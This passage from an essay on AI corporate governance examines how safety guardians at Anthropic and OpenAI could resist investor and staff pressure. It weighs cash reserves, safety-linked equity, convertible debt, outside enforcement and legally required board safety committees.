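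Independent funding limits how much money investors can withdraw. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long pause, whereas OpenAI in 2023 depended heavily on one partner. Cash does not stop staff from leaving, but it lets the company keep paying them while people calm down.

A developer can do less about a rival that is ready to hire its staff. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A developer could ask its main investor to promise not to hire its staff in large numbers during a dispute, though competition law limits such promises. If rivals had to follow the same safety rules, work that moved to them would do less harm, which would raise the break-even share.

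Narrow decisions are the easiest to defend, as the delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee suggest. But narrow powers depend on accurate information from managers. If the guardian no longer believes the chief executive, as happened in 2023, it may have no narrow way to solve the problem.

A company can also change what people gain by opposing the guardian. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, with a body like Anthropic's Trust judging whether it has. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear long after a three-year award has paid out. It also discusses debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose overriding the guardian triggered a conversion that cost existing investors 20% of the value of their stake. They would then tolerate a loss of up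 to 50% before using the override, and the cancellation of the profitable model would stand. The chapter's main objection to such debt is that private startups cannot find enough socially minded buyers. Anthropic's listing makes this less of a problem, because a public company can sell debt to a much wider range of buyers.

In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has a more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. A post on LexBlog attributes this more to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders than to structure. That is plausible, but Anthropic's guardian had no need to overrule leaders who were already taking the risk, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if they lost that conviction.

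### Enforcement from outside

Tallarita (2024) argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* that a board protected from investors still needs somebody to make sure it pursues the mission. A contract can forbid particular acts, such as selling technology to a profit-seeking company, but it cannot specify whom to appoint as chief executive or when to dismiss them. He therefore wants AI companies to publish as much as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the legal power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. Anthropic's listing has brought much of that disclosure, but there is little sign of outside enforcement powers or incentives, apart from stockholders' limited right to sue.

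Tallarita also thought that state attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did better with OpenAI in 2025, but that case was exceptionally prominent, and they may have less time for routine supervision.

Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are experts in the subject. The committee would commission regular audits and recommend safety procedures to the full board, much as an audit committee oversees a listed company's accounts. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money but think the danger justifies it.

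A big advantage of a legal requirement over a voluntary guardian is that stockholders and staff cannot vote to abolish it. It would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would have less to lose. But the required committee would mostly make recommendations, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. The required committee's members would also be directors, and stockholders could replace them unless the law protected their seats.

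Tallarita might also question the choice of experts. He wants directors with "cognitive distance", who see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thought the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too little cognitive distance because many of its members were AI experts. He had a similar worry about the business figures who replaced them. A committee with one or two technical experts and someone used to handling a corporate crisis might satisfy both proposals, though it would not follow Fan and Nguyen's exactly.

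The larger weakness is that companies can choose which state's law governs them. If Delaware required a safety committee and Nevada did not, a developer could reincorporate in Nevada, as The Trade Desk set out to do for other reasons. A federal law would apply in both states, but in 2025 Fan and Nguyen saw little prospect of federal AI safety rules.
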